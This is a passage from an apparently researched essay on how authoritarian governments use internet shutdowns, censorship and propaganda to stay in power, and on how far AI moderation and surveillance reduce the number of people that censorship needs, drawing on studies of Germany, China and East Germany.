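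The table leaves out Iran's second shutdown, from March to May, because it began during a war and wasn't mainly a response to protests. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) treats it as a way of governing in wartime. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that access afterwards was slower and more heavily censored, and that users had trouble reaching Instagram and TikTok even with circumvention tools. The regime and its restrictions were still in place in November, according to *Iran Regime's Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People's Future* (Novak, 2026), published on a website hostile to the government.

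Shutdowns were not enough to keep governments in power. Four of the seven governments fell, including Egypt's and Bangladesh's, which had cut off nearly the whole country. Killing protesters wasn't enough either, since Bangladesh's government killed far more people than Uganda's did and still fell. The outcomes matched the loyalty of the security services much more closely. All three governments that survived had forces willing to keep using violence, and none of the four that fell could count on the army at the end.

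That comparison may overstate how decisive loyalty was. Observers judge loyalty partly by the outcome, so an army that is privately wavering looks loyal if the crisis ends before it defects. If Singh is right that officers try to back the winning side, their loyalty also depends on the size of the crowds. A shutdown that keeps the crowds small might then help keep the army loyal, and readers of the table would attribute the shutdown's effect to the army.

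The challenges also differed in severity. Uganda's government faced a disputed election but no uprising on the scale of Egypt's, and it might well have survived with the internet on, so its survival is weak evidence that shutdowns keep rulers in power.

The table can't show whether shutdowns were necessary, because all seven governments restricted the internet. Hong Kong and Iran, however, show that a total shutdown isn't always necessary. Hong Kong's government, backed by a loyal police force and the Chinese state, outlasted months of enormous protests in 2019 without shutting down the internet. Iran's government put down the protests of 2022 by blocking platforms and cutting mobile data locally or in the evenings, without a national shutdown like those of 2019 and 2026. A total shutdown may have been necessary in January 2026, when Iran's government faced a larger challenge.

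Sudan's next rulers are a closer match for Myanmar's, because they too were soldiers who had just taken power. On 3 June 2019, less than two months after removing Bashir, paramilitaries massacred protesters at a sit-in in Khartoum, and the authorities then shut down the internet nationwide, as Rydzak and colleagues recount. Huge crowds marched on 30 June anyway, and within days the generals agreed to share power with civilians. Myanmar's generals never had to share power. Both juntas had cut the internet and killed protesters, so neither measure explains the difference. The strength of Sudan's unions and the rivalry between its army and its paramilitaries are more likely reasons.

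These studies measure protests or deaths, and none estimates how much a shutdown changes a ruler's chance of staying in office. My best guess from the cases is that it changes that chance little when the army has already chosen a side, and more when loyal forces are overstretched and a few weeks of calm would let them recover.

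## How much do everyday censorship and propaganda keep regimes in power?

Everyday censorship and propaganda change what people know and believe, and they probably reduce protest. It is much harder to tell whether they keep rulers in office, because a government that controls information well usually also has effective police and a loyal army. Evidence from Germany in the early 1930s partly avoids this problem. The same radio network broadcast against the Nazis until January 1933 and for them afterwards, so economists could compare its effects on the same places before and after the switch.

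### German radio before and after Hitler took office

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares estimated radio reception in 958 districts with the results of five parliamentary elections from 1928 to 1933. The estimates are based on the transmitters' power and position and the terrain. German radio carried almost no politics until 1929, when the government began broadcasting against the nationalist right and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler gained control of the network when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he spoke 16 times in the five-week election campaign that followed.

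In 1928, Nazi support had no link with radio reception. By September 1930, the party was gaining less support where people could hear the government's broadcasts. It won 18.2% of the vote, and the study estimates that it would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, radio instead increased the Nazi vote. The party won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41% or so without radio. The difference of 2.9 points is roughly a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

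Transmitters stood mostly in or near big cities, where people would have voted differently from the countryside even without radio. But a fixed difference between city and countryside can't explain why good reception hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933. Another change during those five weeks, such as the arrests of Communist leaders, might explain the 1933 result if it affected districts with good reception more.

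The government's broadcasts seem to have persuaded a larger share of their audience than Hitler's did. Assuming four voters listened to each radio with a paid subscription, Adena and colleagues estimate that the government's broadcasts in 1930 changed the votes of 36.8% of the listeners whose votes they could have changed, compared with 9.8% for Hitler's in 1933. Putting people off a party is easier than winning them over to it, and the Nazis were mainly courting poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

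An effect of 2.9 points can matter in a close election. The Nazis' nationalist partners won 8%, so without the 2.9 points the coalition would have had about 49% of the vote instead of a majority. But conservative politicians, not radio, put Hitler in office, through negotiations that ended before he had any airtime. And the law that let him rule by decree needed a two-thirds majority, which he got by keeping the Communist deputies out of parliament and winning over the Centre Party.

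Radio also appears to have helped the Nazis recruit. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of the people who joined the party in early 1933 to radio propaganda. That figure is probably too high to take literally, because it compares Germany with a hypothetical Germany where nobody had a radio, and even the worst-served district had more than four subscriptions per 100 households. Some recruits may also have joined without changing their politics, because they learned from the radio that the Nazis were winning and membership had become useful. Singh thinks officers in a coup follow the expected winner in the same way.

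The Nazi regime's later radio propaganda changed some minds, though not always in the direction the regime wanted. Before 1942, deportations of Jews depended heavily on denunciations by neighbours. On average, a city had about 21% more deportations for each standard deviation increase in signal strength. But stronger reception reduced deportations in cities with little history of antisemitism, which the study identified partly by whether people there had attacked Jews during the Black Death. If the broadcasts had only told listeners that persecution would go unpunished, they would not have reduced it anywhere, so some people in those cities seem to have heard the propaganda and thought worse of the regime.

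### What Chinese censors delete

German voters in 1930 had newspapers and party meetings as well as the radio. The Chinese government limits nearly all alternatives to its own media, and most research on modern censorship is about China.

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts built a system that copied posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before the censors could read them, then checked which had disappeared. Over six months in 2011, it collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. The researchers analysed a random sample of 127,283 of them.

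If the government was trying to silence criticism, censors should delete attacks on officials more often than praise. If it was trying to stop people from organising, they should delete posts about anything that might bring a crowd together, including posts that took the government's side. The deletions followed the second pattern. According to a summary of the results by Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool, when posts about a protest or similar event surged, the share that censors deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points. When posts about a government policy or an ordinary news story surged, the share fell slightly.

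Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, for example, describes a sharp rise in deletions after Ai Weiwei's arrest on 3 April 2011. King attributes the rise to the risk of protests over the arrest.

The theory of common knowledge would predict this. Complaints that don't bring people together can even be useful to the central government, which often leaves posts about local corruption online so it can monitor local officials.

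The study missed criticism that people didn't dare to write or that automatic keyword filters blocked. Other researchers give criticism a larger role in what gets censored. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites a 2014 study by Tai, who argued that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Talgatova reports later findings that censors were fairly tolerant of complaints about the government's performance but much less tolerant of challenges to the party's right to rule. She also cites a recent estimate that about 70% of what Chinese censors remove isn't political.

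Deletions are good evidence of what a government fears. They can't show whether the protests would have happened if the posts had stayed up.

### Inconvenience and indifference

Molly Roberts, one of the researchers on the deletion study, argued in her 2018 book *Censored* that most Chinese censorship works by inconveniencing people. Talgatova summarises the three methods she describes: fear (threatening punishment), friction (making information slower or more troublesome to reach) and flooding (burying it under other material). Roberts thinks friction does more than fear to control ordinary people. A determined reader can still reach a blocked site, but someone who is only mildly curious will give up when the page doesn't load.

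In the mid-2010s, software for getting around China's blocks cost at most $25 a month and was sometimes free. Only about 3% of the country's internet users regularly paid for it.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news sites, first with newsletters about the sites and then with quizzes with small prizes.

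Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students who got it without encouragement never used it, and fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* The encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and kept reading after the prizes stopped. When the experiment ended, about 23% of these new readers paid to keep their access.

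Reading the news changed the students' views. They knew more about censored events such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, and were more pessimistic about China's economy. Compared with students who hadn't had this exposure, their trust in the government was 21.3% lower and they were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest. Disillusioned students who leave for graduate school are a much smaller problem for the government than those who stay and organise.

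Chen and Yang doubt that fear had been holding the students back, because a few months of encouragement had such a lasting effect. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to weaken censorship "need to tell people where to look". The experiment may understate the role of fear, though, because a student who gets the software from a university research team, along with hundreds of others, probably feels safer than one who has to find it alone.

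The news also spread slowly. If a student who read foreign sites knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. When Chen and Yang put this rate into a simple model of the student population, giving many more students free access left most of them uninformed, but giving all of them both access and encouragement eventually informed nearly everyone. The model assumes the government would not react, which is reasonable for an experiment with 1,800 people but unlikely if millions were involved. It also leaves out friends and relatives outside the dormitory, who might help the news spread faster.

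Governments can accidentally create demand for ways around their own censorship. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the Hong Kong protests. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Roberts, who found that the block led many users to look for circumvention tools. These users only wanted Instagram back, but the same tools opened every other blocked site, and many went on to visit those for the first time. Making a site harder to reach works best when people have never used it, because blocking one they use every day gives them a reason to learn how to get round the censors.

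### What the internet does to trust and protest

If low demand for uncensored news protects Chinese censorship, people in less controlled countries should change their minds about their governments when they get online. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) compared the spread of 3G mobile networks across 2,232 regions of 116 countries with Gallup polls of about 840,000 people, and found that approval of the government fell on average as mobile internet arrived. Approval fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and it fell further where they did censor newspapers and television, presumably because people could now read news that the press had kept from them.

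This is among the best evidence that internet censorship protects a government's reputation. But people living under heavy censorship may also be afraid to tell a pollster they disapprove of the government, which would hide a fall in approval.

Lower approval doesn't necessarily lead to protest. In *Modelling temporal dynamics*, Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023) compared internet use with the number of anti-government protests in 151 countries from 1990 to 2020. Until 2010, non-democracies had more protests as more of their people went online. After 2010 they no longer did, which suggests that rulers had adapted. Yet the amount of censorship in a country made little difference to the link between internet use and protest. Kuznetsova and Tolbert suggest that regimes may have turned to distraction and disinformation, but their data don't measure either. The people most likely to protest may also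 have been online already by 2010, so connecting the rest added few protesters.

### When propaganda works

Findings about propaganda are just as mixed. Talgatova quotes an earlier review, which concluded that "virtually every conceivable relationship has been found" between information control and public behaviour. Some of the disagreement disappears when studies separate propaganda that persuades from propaganda that intimidates.

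Persuasive propaganda seems to work best when people barely notice it. Television dramas about corruption, for example, admit that the problem exists and show honest officials solving it. In one study that Talgatova reviews, propaganda attacking a foreign country made people dislike that country but did little to improve their opinion of their own government. Persuasion also tends to fail in a crisis, when people can compare the official story with their own lives. A story that keeps changing can reduce trust.

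Crude propaganda can work even if nobody believes it. A government that fills every channel with the same implausible praise shows that it has the power to do so, and that protesting would be dangerous. So people may stay at home without thinking any better of the ruler. This effect is closer to the regime-change game, in which citizens care mainly about how strong the regime is and what others will do.

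### Informational autocracy

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman make the strongest case that persuasion keeps autocrats in power. They argue that many modern autocrats rule mainly by convincing people that they govern well, whereas earlier dictators relied on terror and ideology. They call the modern form informational autocracy.

In Guriev and Treisman's model, citizens would remove an incompetent ruler, but they can't observe competence directly. They judge it from their living standards and from what they hear. A small, educated elite knows the truth and could tell everyone else. An incompetent ruler can buy the elite's silence, censor its messages or drown them out with propaganda. He can also use violence, but doing so openly suggests to citizens that he is incompetent, since a ruler whom people thought competent wouldn't need it. Guriev and Treisman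 support the theory with data showing that recent dictators have killed and imprisoned fewer political opponents than earlier ones.

Fujimori's Peru provides an unusual measure of what control of the media is worth. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and kept records. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, found that a typical bribe to the owner of a television channel was about a hundred times as large as one to a politician. Owners were richer and could hold out for more, so the size of the bribes doesn't directly measure political importance. But Montesinos evidently valued television highly. The government collapsed in 2000 after a small cable channel that he didn't control showed a video of him bribing a congressman.

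Critics of the theory doubt that persuasion has replaced force. Talgatova cites Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, who argue that propaganda and repression are complements and often rise together. A low number of political killings may mean that the public admires the ruler, but it may also mean that past violence frightened his opponents so much that he no longer needs much violence.

Persuasion may also not be enough in a crisis. Russia tolerated some independent media for two decades, then closed nearly all that remained after invading Ukraine in 2022. Iran's government had long used censorship and state television, but in January 2026 it still resorted to shooting thousands of people. The theory probably describes day-to-day rule in many autocracies better than it describes how autocrats survive crises.

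### Do regimes that control information last longer?

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, studied this question using data on the world's dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They scored each country's digital repression using expert ratings of six practices, including internet filtering, shutdowns, and the monitoring and censorship of social media.

When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by one unit, which is slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average dictatorship had a 58% chance of a protest in a given year, so the effect is modest.

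In years when a government tightened its control of the internet, it also tended to torture and kill more people, which suggests that digital repression wasn't a substitute for violence. Frantz and colleagues think that surveillance helps the police identify whom to target. They give the example of Egypt, where the government hacked dissidents' phones and then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. Gohdes suggested the same explanation for targeted killings in Syria. Another possibility is that governments increase both kinds of repression when they feel threatened. Frantz and colleagues found that violence didn't tend to come before digital repression, but a shared cause could still produce both.

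Cambodia shows how hard it is to separate the effects of censorship from those of other repression. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government blocked Facebook for a time, set up a unit to monitor the internet and took new powers over telecom companies. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also put down the protests by force, and in 2017 the courts dissolved the main opposition party.

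The results for survival are weaker. Dictatorships with one unit more digital repression had a risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower each year. The average risk was 3.7%, so this would be a reduction of about a third. Over ten years, the chance of collapse would fall from about 31% to 22%. But the estimate isn't reliable. It was not statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used other standard methods, and it was close to zero when they looked at changes within each regime instead of comparing regimes with one another.

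With only 41 collapses in the data, the study could easily miss a real effect of digital repression on regime survival. But nobody has shown a large effect, and Talgatova's review, written six years later, still treats the effect on regime stability as an open question.

### Force, money and loyal insiders

Censoring the public does little to stop coups, the most common way autocrats are forced from power, because the plotters are generals and ministers who know each other and don't rely on the newspapers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two thirds, and popular uprisings removed 32.

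Svolik's figures are about leaders, but a regime may continue when one general replaces another. Frantz and colleagues count the ends of whole regimes and find that protests have overtaken coups as a cause. From 1946 to 2000, coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell, and protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended only 9% and protests 23%. Rulers therefore have more reason than before to control what the public knows, though the fall of Mubarak and Bashir still depended on what their armies did.

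Some regimes have fallen despite very tight control of the internet, and others have lasted with very little. Frantz and colleagues ranked Tunisia's government third for digital repression, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan. The government fell in 2011 after a few weeks of protest, when the army would not defend it. Mozambique's ruling party is near the bottom of the same ranking and has been in power since 1975. These are only two cases, and a party can control the press and broadcasters without doing much online, but they count against the idea that control of the internet is essential.

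Spending can partly substitute for censorship. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and benefits. Money can also help a ruler control information, since it can buy television stations as well as the loyalty of generals. No study here measures and compares how much force, money, elite loyalty and information control each help keep regimes in power. Judging by how regimes fall, the loyalty of armed insiders seems to matter most, while information control seems mainly to reduce how often a ruler has to rely on that loyalty.

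### Settled rule and the months after a seizure

An established regime can control information with little effort. People have grown up with the official media, most don't know what they are missing, and small obstacles are enough to keep them from looking. It also has other protections, such as police who know the opposition and officials whose careers depend on the ruler. Censorship and propaganda probably make its rule more comfortable and somewhat safer, but many rulers could survive losing some control of information if their forces stayed loyal.

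A new ruler, unlike an established one, takes over a public that is used to other sources of news, and opponents who still have their organisations and contacts. Information control can help him more, but it is also harder to impose. When Myanmar's generals blocked Facebook, many people who had used it every day found a way round the block. It was much easier to keep foreign news from Chinese students who had never read it.

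Germany shows how quickly a new government can control information when it also controls the police. Within five weeks of Hitler's appointment, his government had barred rival parties from the radio and suspended press freedom. By the summer it had closed every independent newspaper. Propaganda brought in votes and recruits, while arrests and violence removed potential competitors. The radio study can measure how many votes propaganda won, but not how many Hitler would have needed if the opposition had remained free.

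Fujimori consolidated power with much less control of information. Soldiers briefly occupied newsrooms after his 1992 coup, but critical newspapers and magazines kept publishing. The army supported him, and his approval rating was around 80% because many Peruvians despised the Congress he had closed. The largest known bribes to television owners came years later, when he was less popular and wanted a third term. His case suggests that a ruler who is already popular may not need to control information to consolidate power. Rulers as widely hated as Myanmar's generals have to rely on force whatever they do to the news.

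## Does AI reduce the number of people needed to control information?

AI already does much of the reading that Chinese censors used to do by hand, and it could let a few thousand people review as many posts as 174,000 could without it. It saves much less labour on shutdowns, which never needed many people, and on arrests, which still need police. The amount saved depends on how many people did the work before, and the best records of that come from East Germany.

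### The workforce before AI

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, inspected mail, eavesdropped on critics and recruited citizens to report on people they knew. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to BStU, the agency that took charge of the Stasi's files. Published ratios of Stasi workers to population vary widely because they are based on different groups of people.

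| Who is counted | Number | Share of about 16.7 million East Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff and all informants | 280,000 | 1 in 60 |
| All informants | 189,000 | 1 in 88 |
| Informants, without those of the foreign spying arm | 173,000 | 1 in 97 |
| Same, without keepers of meeting places and known loyalists | 109,000 | 1 in 153 |

DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) counts all the Stasi's informants and rounds the result to one in 100 East Germans. The historian Gary Bruce, in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (Spiekermann, 2014), gets one in 50 by adding the full-time staff to the 173,000 informants and comparing the total with only the population aged 18 to 80.

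The lowest figure comes from a dispute that began in 2013, when the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued that two groups of files didn't belong in the total. About 30,000 files concerned rooms and flats used for secret meetings, and about 33,000 concerned people known to support the state, many of whom would have talked to the Stasi anyway as part of their jobs. The German government defended the higher total in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013), a reply to questions from members of parliament.

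The archive then checked samples of both groups. BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) found that 49% of 502 usable files on meeting places did not involve a recruited civilian, although the destruction of files in 1989 may have distorted the sample. It recommended keeping both groups in the total, but warned that the Stasi had counted files, many of which had lain untouched for long periods. The number of active informants was therefore probably well below 189,000.

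The full-time figure also overstates how many people were watching the public. In the rural district of Perleberg, only 24 of the Stasi's 53 employees worked directly on surveillance. The others were mostly clerks and guards. In 1987 those 24 officers held 2,787 meetings with informants and received more than 5,000 reports, or over 200 reports per officer. Handling that many reports took a lot of labour, and AI does this kind of work well.

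A secret police force can also manage with far fewer people if the public helps. The Stasi had roughly 40 times as many employees per head of population as the prewar Gestapo, which had about 7,000 for a population more than three times East Germany's. The Gestapo relied more on people denouncing each other unprompted. The Stasi's size didn't save the East German government, which fell when the Stasi was near its largest.

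China's online censorship employs a much smaller share of the population than the Stasi did. King and colleagues reported in 2013 that individual sites had up to 1,000 censors. They also cited estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors, and 250,000 to 300,000 people paid to post comments that suited the government. Excluding the sites' own censors, that is about one for every 3,800 to 5,000 people in China. The comparison is loose because the Stasi also investigated crimes and spied abroad.

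Company censors are harder to count. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* found more than 1.73 million advertisements for censorship-related jobs in China between 2015 and 2022. Its software identified about 560,000 of these "with high confidence". Neither number is a count of censors, because companies advertise again when someone leaves, and in the early years most of the ads were for editors or website managers who would censor as a side duty. By 2018 most were for full-time censors.

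The same research found no evidence that better text and image analysis had much effect on hiring. But its data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they provide little evidence about language models.

### How a post is reviewed

In 2013, King and colleagues judged that Chinese censors mostly read posts by hand, with some help from software. Software now usually reviews posts first, and people handle the ones it can't classify.

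When someone submits a post, the platform first checks it against lists of banned words and word combinations. In *II. Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson quote an example that an employee of a Chinese search company gave an interviewer: "concentration camp" is acceptable by itself but becomes sensitive next to "Xinjiang". Platforms also scan images, sound and live video.

A classifier then estimates how likely the post is to break the rules. Depending on the estimate, the software blocks the post, limits its spread or queues it for a person to review. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report, describes this process in a system that the search company Baidu sells to other firms. Some sites hold back doubtful posts until someone has reviewed them. Lantern's summary of a 2014 experiment describes censors reading such posts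 and deciding within about a day whether to publish them.

The search company employee said frontline reviewers each check more than 10,000 items a day from the queue, which allows about three seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. Second-line reviewers, who monitor the frontline's work, each check about 50,000 a day. The company uses the reviewers' decisions to retrain the model, which helps it handle more of the queue without them.

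Review continues after publication. Staff watch dashboards for sudden surges in sensitive terms, and platforms report some users to the authorities. Batke and Edelson cite a study which found that platforms decide whom to report based more on a user's influence and how widely a post is spreading than on its content.

Automation has gradually closed some of the easier ways around censorship. Chinese users often replace a banned word with characters that sound the same. As late as 2015, posts that did this stayed online three times as long as similar posts that didn't, but by 2021 Baidu and Tencent were checking for these substitutions.

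Software can also censor conversations that no human workforce could keep up with. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about the exchange. The message appeared on the sender's computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

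### Why companies still hire reviewers

Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of China's online censorship, but that companies still need people to interpret satire, coded language and changes in what the Communist Party will tolerate. Most of the 100 job advertisements they examined from 2025 asked for little more than a degree and basic computer skills, though some asked for "political acumen" or a command of Uyghur or Tibetan. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. Many of the jobs included reporting the software's mistakes to the engineers.

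Better models will probably take over much of this work, as Ryan and colleagues expect. Software can learn to understand a joke, but deciding what to ban is harder to automate when nobody has announced a rule. The government gives companies instructions on particular cases but no complete list of forbidden words, and punishes them for what they miss. Someone therefore has to guess what officials will object to next and take responsibility for the guess.

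Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, emphasises a shortage of training data for software that detects dissent. The software learns from examples, but people who fear punishment voice dissent less often or in coded language that the software hasn't seen. Training it on posts from X or Facebook would help only partly, because people on those platforms discuss politics in a different style, with different slang.

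In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that the system's main strength was sorting information and profiling users on a large scale, which supports other kinds of control.

The gap doesn't show that the software worked badly. People who spend three seconds on each post also make mistakes, and a company that fears punishment may prefer software that deletes more than a person would. A better test would measure how many of the posts the government wanted removed stayed online under each method.

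Companies may be able to rely more on software as they adapt language models to censorship. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset for training such a model. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a model trained on it would make the state's control much more efficient and precise. Nobody has established where the dataset came from, and its existence doesn't show that anyone used the model.

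It is hard to tell whether companies now employ fewer censors. The 2025 advertisements show that they are still hiring, but a company that had cut its censors from 3,000 to 1,000 would also advertise to replace people who left.

Government spending is an even less sensitive measure. Law wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI had significantly reduced the cost of what China calls "stability maintenance" (public security in general). A Taiwanese estimate put that cost at 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019. Even 174,000 reviewers on 4,500 yuan a month would cost only 0.7% of this, and private companies pay most of them, so nearly all human censorship jobs could disappear without visibly changing the total.

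### A worked example

Suppose people in a country publish 500 million posts a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each. One person can read 2,880 posts in an eight-hour shift, so reading every post would take about 174,000 people. If software handles 99% of the posts and sends the other 1% to people, about 1,700 reviewers are enough.

The number depends heavily on how many posts the software escalates and how long people spend on each one. Escalated posts are the difficult ones, so the right-hand column is based on a full minute per post.

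| Posts sent to people | Reviewers at 10 seconds a post | Reviewers at 60 seconds a post |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17,400 | 104,000 |
| 5% | 8,700 | 52,000 |
| 1% | 1,700 | 10,400 |
| 0.1% | 170 | 1,040 |

These are the people needed on a given day. Giving everyone two days off a week would raise every figure by 40%.

The software would cost little. If a post and the instructions for judging it total 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens, scanning every post would cost $15,000 a day, or about $450,000 a month. At $630 a month each, the middle of the pay range in the advertisements, 1,700 reviewers would cost about $1.1 million a month and 174,000 would cost $110 million. Even if the model were ten times as expensive, using it with 1,700 reviewers would cost about 95% less than employing 174,000.

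This comparison exaggerates how many jobs AI replaces, because a government without AI wouldn't hire 174,000 people to read everything. It would use keyword filters, have people check some of the rest and leave most posts unread. AI may increase how much gets read more than it reduces the number of people reading.

The example also assumes that the software makes no mistakes on the posts it handles without human review. If one post in 1,000 is forbidden and the software misses 5% of those, 25,000 forbidden posts stay online every day. A ruler who wants to limit grumbling may accept that, but one who fears even a single call to protest would want the software to send more doubtful cases to human reviewers, which would require more of them.

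The escalation rate would probably rise in a crisis, when people invent slogans and refer to events that are not in the model's training data. If it rose from 1% to 5%, the platforms would need 7,000 more reviewers within days. Law thinks unrest could overload the system in this way, especially if money is short.

But the shortage of reviewers limits careful censorship much more than crude censorship. A government could order platforms to delete every doubtful post. That would need no extra staff, though it would remove many harmless posts and annoy their authors. Plotters would hardly care about this during a coup that lasts a few hours.

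AI can also make more work for censors. *China's internet police losing man-versus-machine duel on social media* (Chen) reports on a police study which found that automated accounts that cleverly avoided detection were wearing out human censors. If such accounts multiplied the number of posts by ten and the software still escalated 1% to humans, the number of reviewers needed in the example would rise from 1,700 to 17,000.

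### Tasks that AI changes less

Shutdowns and blocking already needed few people, as in Uganda, so AI can't save much labour on them. AI might still help a government choose which connections to leave on.

Writing propaganda is much easier to automate. Paid commenters write short, repetitive messages that support an official line, and language models do this well. At $1 per million tokens, a million comments of 150 tokens each would cost $150 to write. Chen reports that the Chinese authorities may respond to hostile bots with automated accounts of their own, or even an AI opinion leader.

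AI can make comments cheaper to write, but it doesn't make readers more attentive, and China could already pay at least 250,000 people to comment online. AI would make more difference to a small group that had just taken power and had no such workforce. The group would still need accounts that looked real and a way to get people to read the comments.

Surveillance involves both watching people and acting on what is seen. Cameras with facial recognition can replace many of the people who used to follow suspects or search through video. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese government contracts for facial recognition and found that local unrest led to more purchases of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is evidence that AI surveillance helps a government that already has a large police force, perhaps just by sending the same officers to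 the right places.

Surveillance can even increase the number of police needed. In the earlier example, the scan of a million people flagged about 10,000 innocent people. If checking each one took an officer two hours, the police would need 2,500 eight-hour shifts. They could ignore most alerts or arrest people without checking, but the arrests would also take officers.

AI saves more labour once a case reaches prosecutors. In April 2025, the Chinese province of Anhui introduced software for handling cases such as theft and dangerous driving. Ryan and colleagues cite a report that it cut the time prosecutors spent reviewing a case by 50 to 70%. If that is right, the same staff could review roughly two to three times as many cases. China's courts and prosecutors could also use this capacity against political opponents.

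### Buying a censorship system

A government without China's experience can buy some of the technology. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their moderation software to smaller Chinese companies, which then need fewer specialists of their own. Chinese firms also sell to foreign governments. Geedge Networks, for example, has supplied internet filtering and monitoring equipment to several countries, including Myanmar.

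Law summarises an analysis by the research group InterSecLab of leaked files about such exports. The systems use AI to look for unusual patterns in internet traffic and flag suspicious users. Human analysts review the alerts, adjust how sensitive the system is and decide what to do. A buyer therefore still needs analysts, but can begin with far fewer people than it would need to build and run everything itself. This might help a new ruler most during consolidation, when there is little time to recruit and train people.

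An imported filter can't do everything Chinese censors do. Chinese platforms remove individual posts because the law requires them to censor their own services. In most countries the popular platforms are foreign and encrypt their traffic, so a filter on the national network may be able to block or slow Facebook but can't delete individual posts. Myanmar's generals could use AI to find critics through their public posts, but to get those posts deleted they would need the platform's cooperation or police to frighten the people who wrote them into removing them.

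### Who can still refuse, leak or delay

Automation leaves fewer people who might expose what is going on or refuse to help. If one reviewer in 1,000 were willing to leak documents, a workforce of 174,000 would contain 174 leakers, and a workforce of 1,700 would contain one or two. A ruler could also vet 1,700 people more carefully and pay them better. But an engineer who runs an automated system may have access to far more than an ordinary reviewer. Someone with access to the leaked training data or the exported systems' files could expose how a whole system works.

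Reviewers were probably never as strong a check on power as soldiers are, so replacing them with software would probably remove less resistance than replacing soldiers. The work is low-paid and needs little training, so a company can quickly replace any reviewer who refuses to do it. Most reviewers also don't seem to have been chosen for their politics. Only about 1% of the job advertisements that the Open Technology Fund studied required Communist Party membership, and this large system may be staffed mostly by people who want an entry-level office job.

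Companies have resisted more effectively, though usually for money. Batke and Edelson cite research by Blake Miller, who examined censored posts and internal chat logs from the social network Weibo. He found that platforms disobeyed some government directives because popular posts kept users interested. AI won't necessarily end this resistance, because a company can make its software lenient, just as it could tell its staff to be lenient.

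AI makes it easier for officials to catch companies that fail to censor forbidden material. In 2020, China's internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would automatically post such material on commercial platforms and record how the platforms responded.

Software can also make refusal harder for the people who remain. In Shanghai, an AI system recommends whether to prosecute suspects and what sentences to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient has to explain why and send a form to a superior, according to Ryan and colleagues. The number of prosecutors may not change, but each has less freedom to be lenient without attracting attention. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow a surveillance platform's instructions without question, even though early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk.

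The Stasi's informants had quieter ways of resisting. People could refuse to inform without being punished, though they didn't know it at the time, and the Stasi would drop a recruit who told anyone about the approach. Others agreed under pressure and then gave poor information. The Stasi complained about such informants in its guidelines, as Bruce explains in Spiekermann. Software that reads messages directly doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to betray a friend, so people can't resist it in these ways.

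A ruler who automates censorship still needs engineers, managers and the police. Engineers can delay or sabotage the system, but there are few of them and they are usually well paid. The police are far more numerous, and the ruler depends on their loyalty about as much as before.

### Does censorship still blind the ruler?

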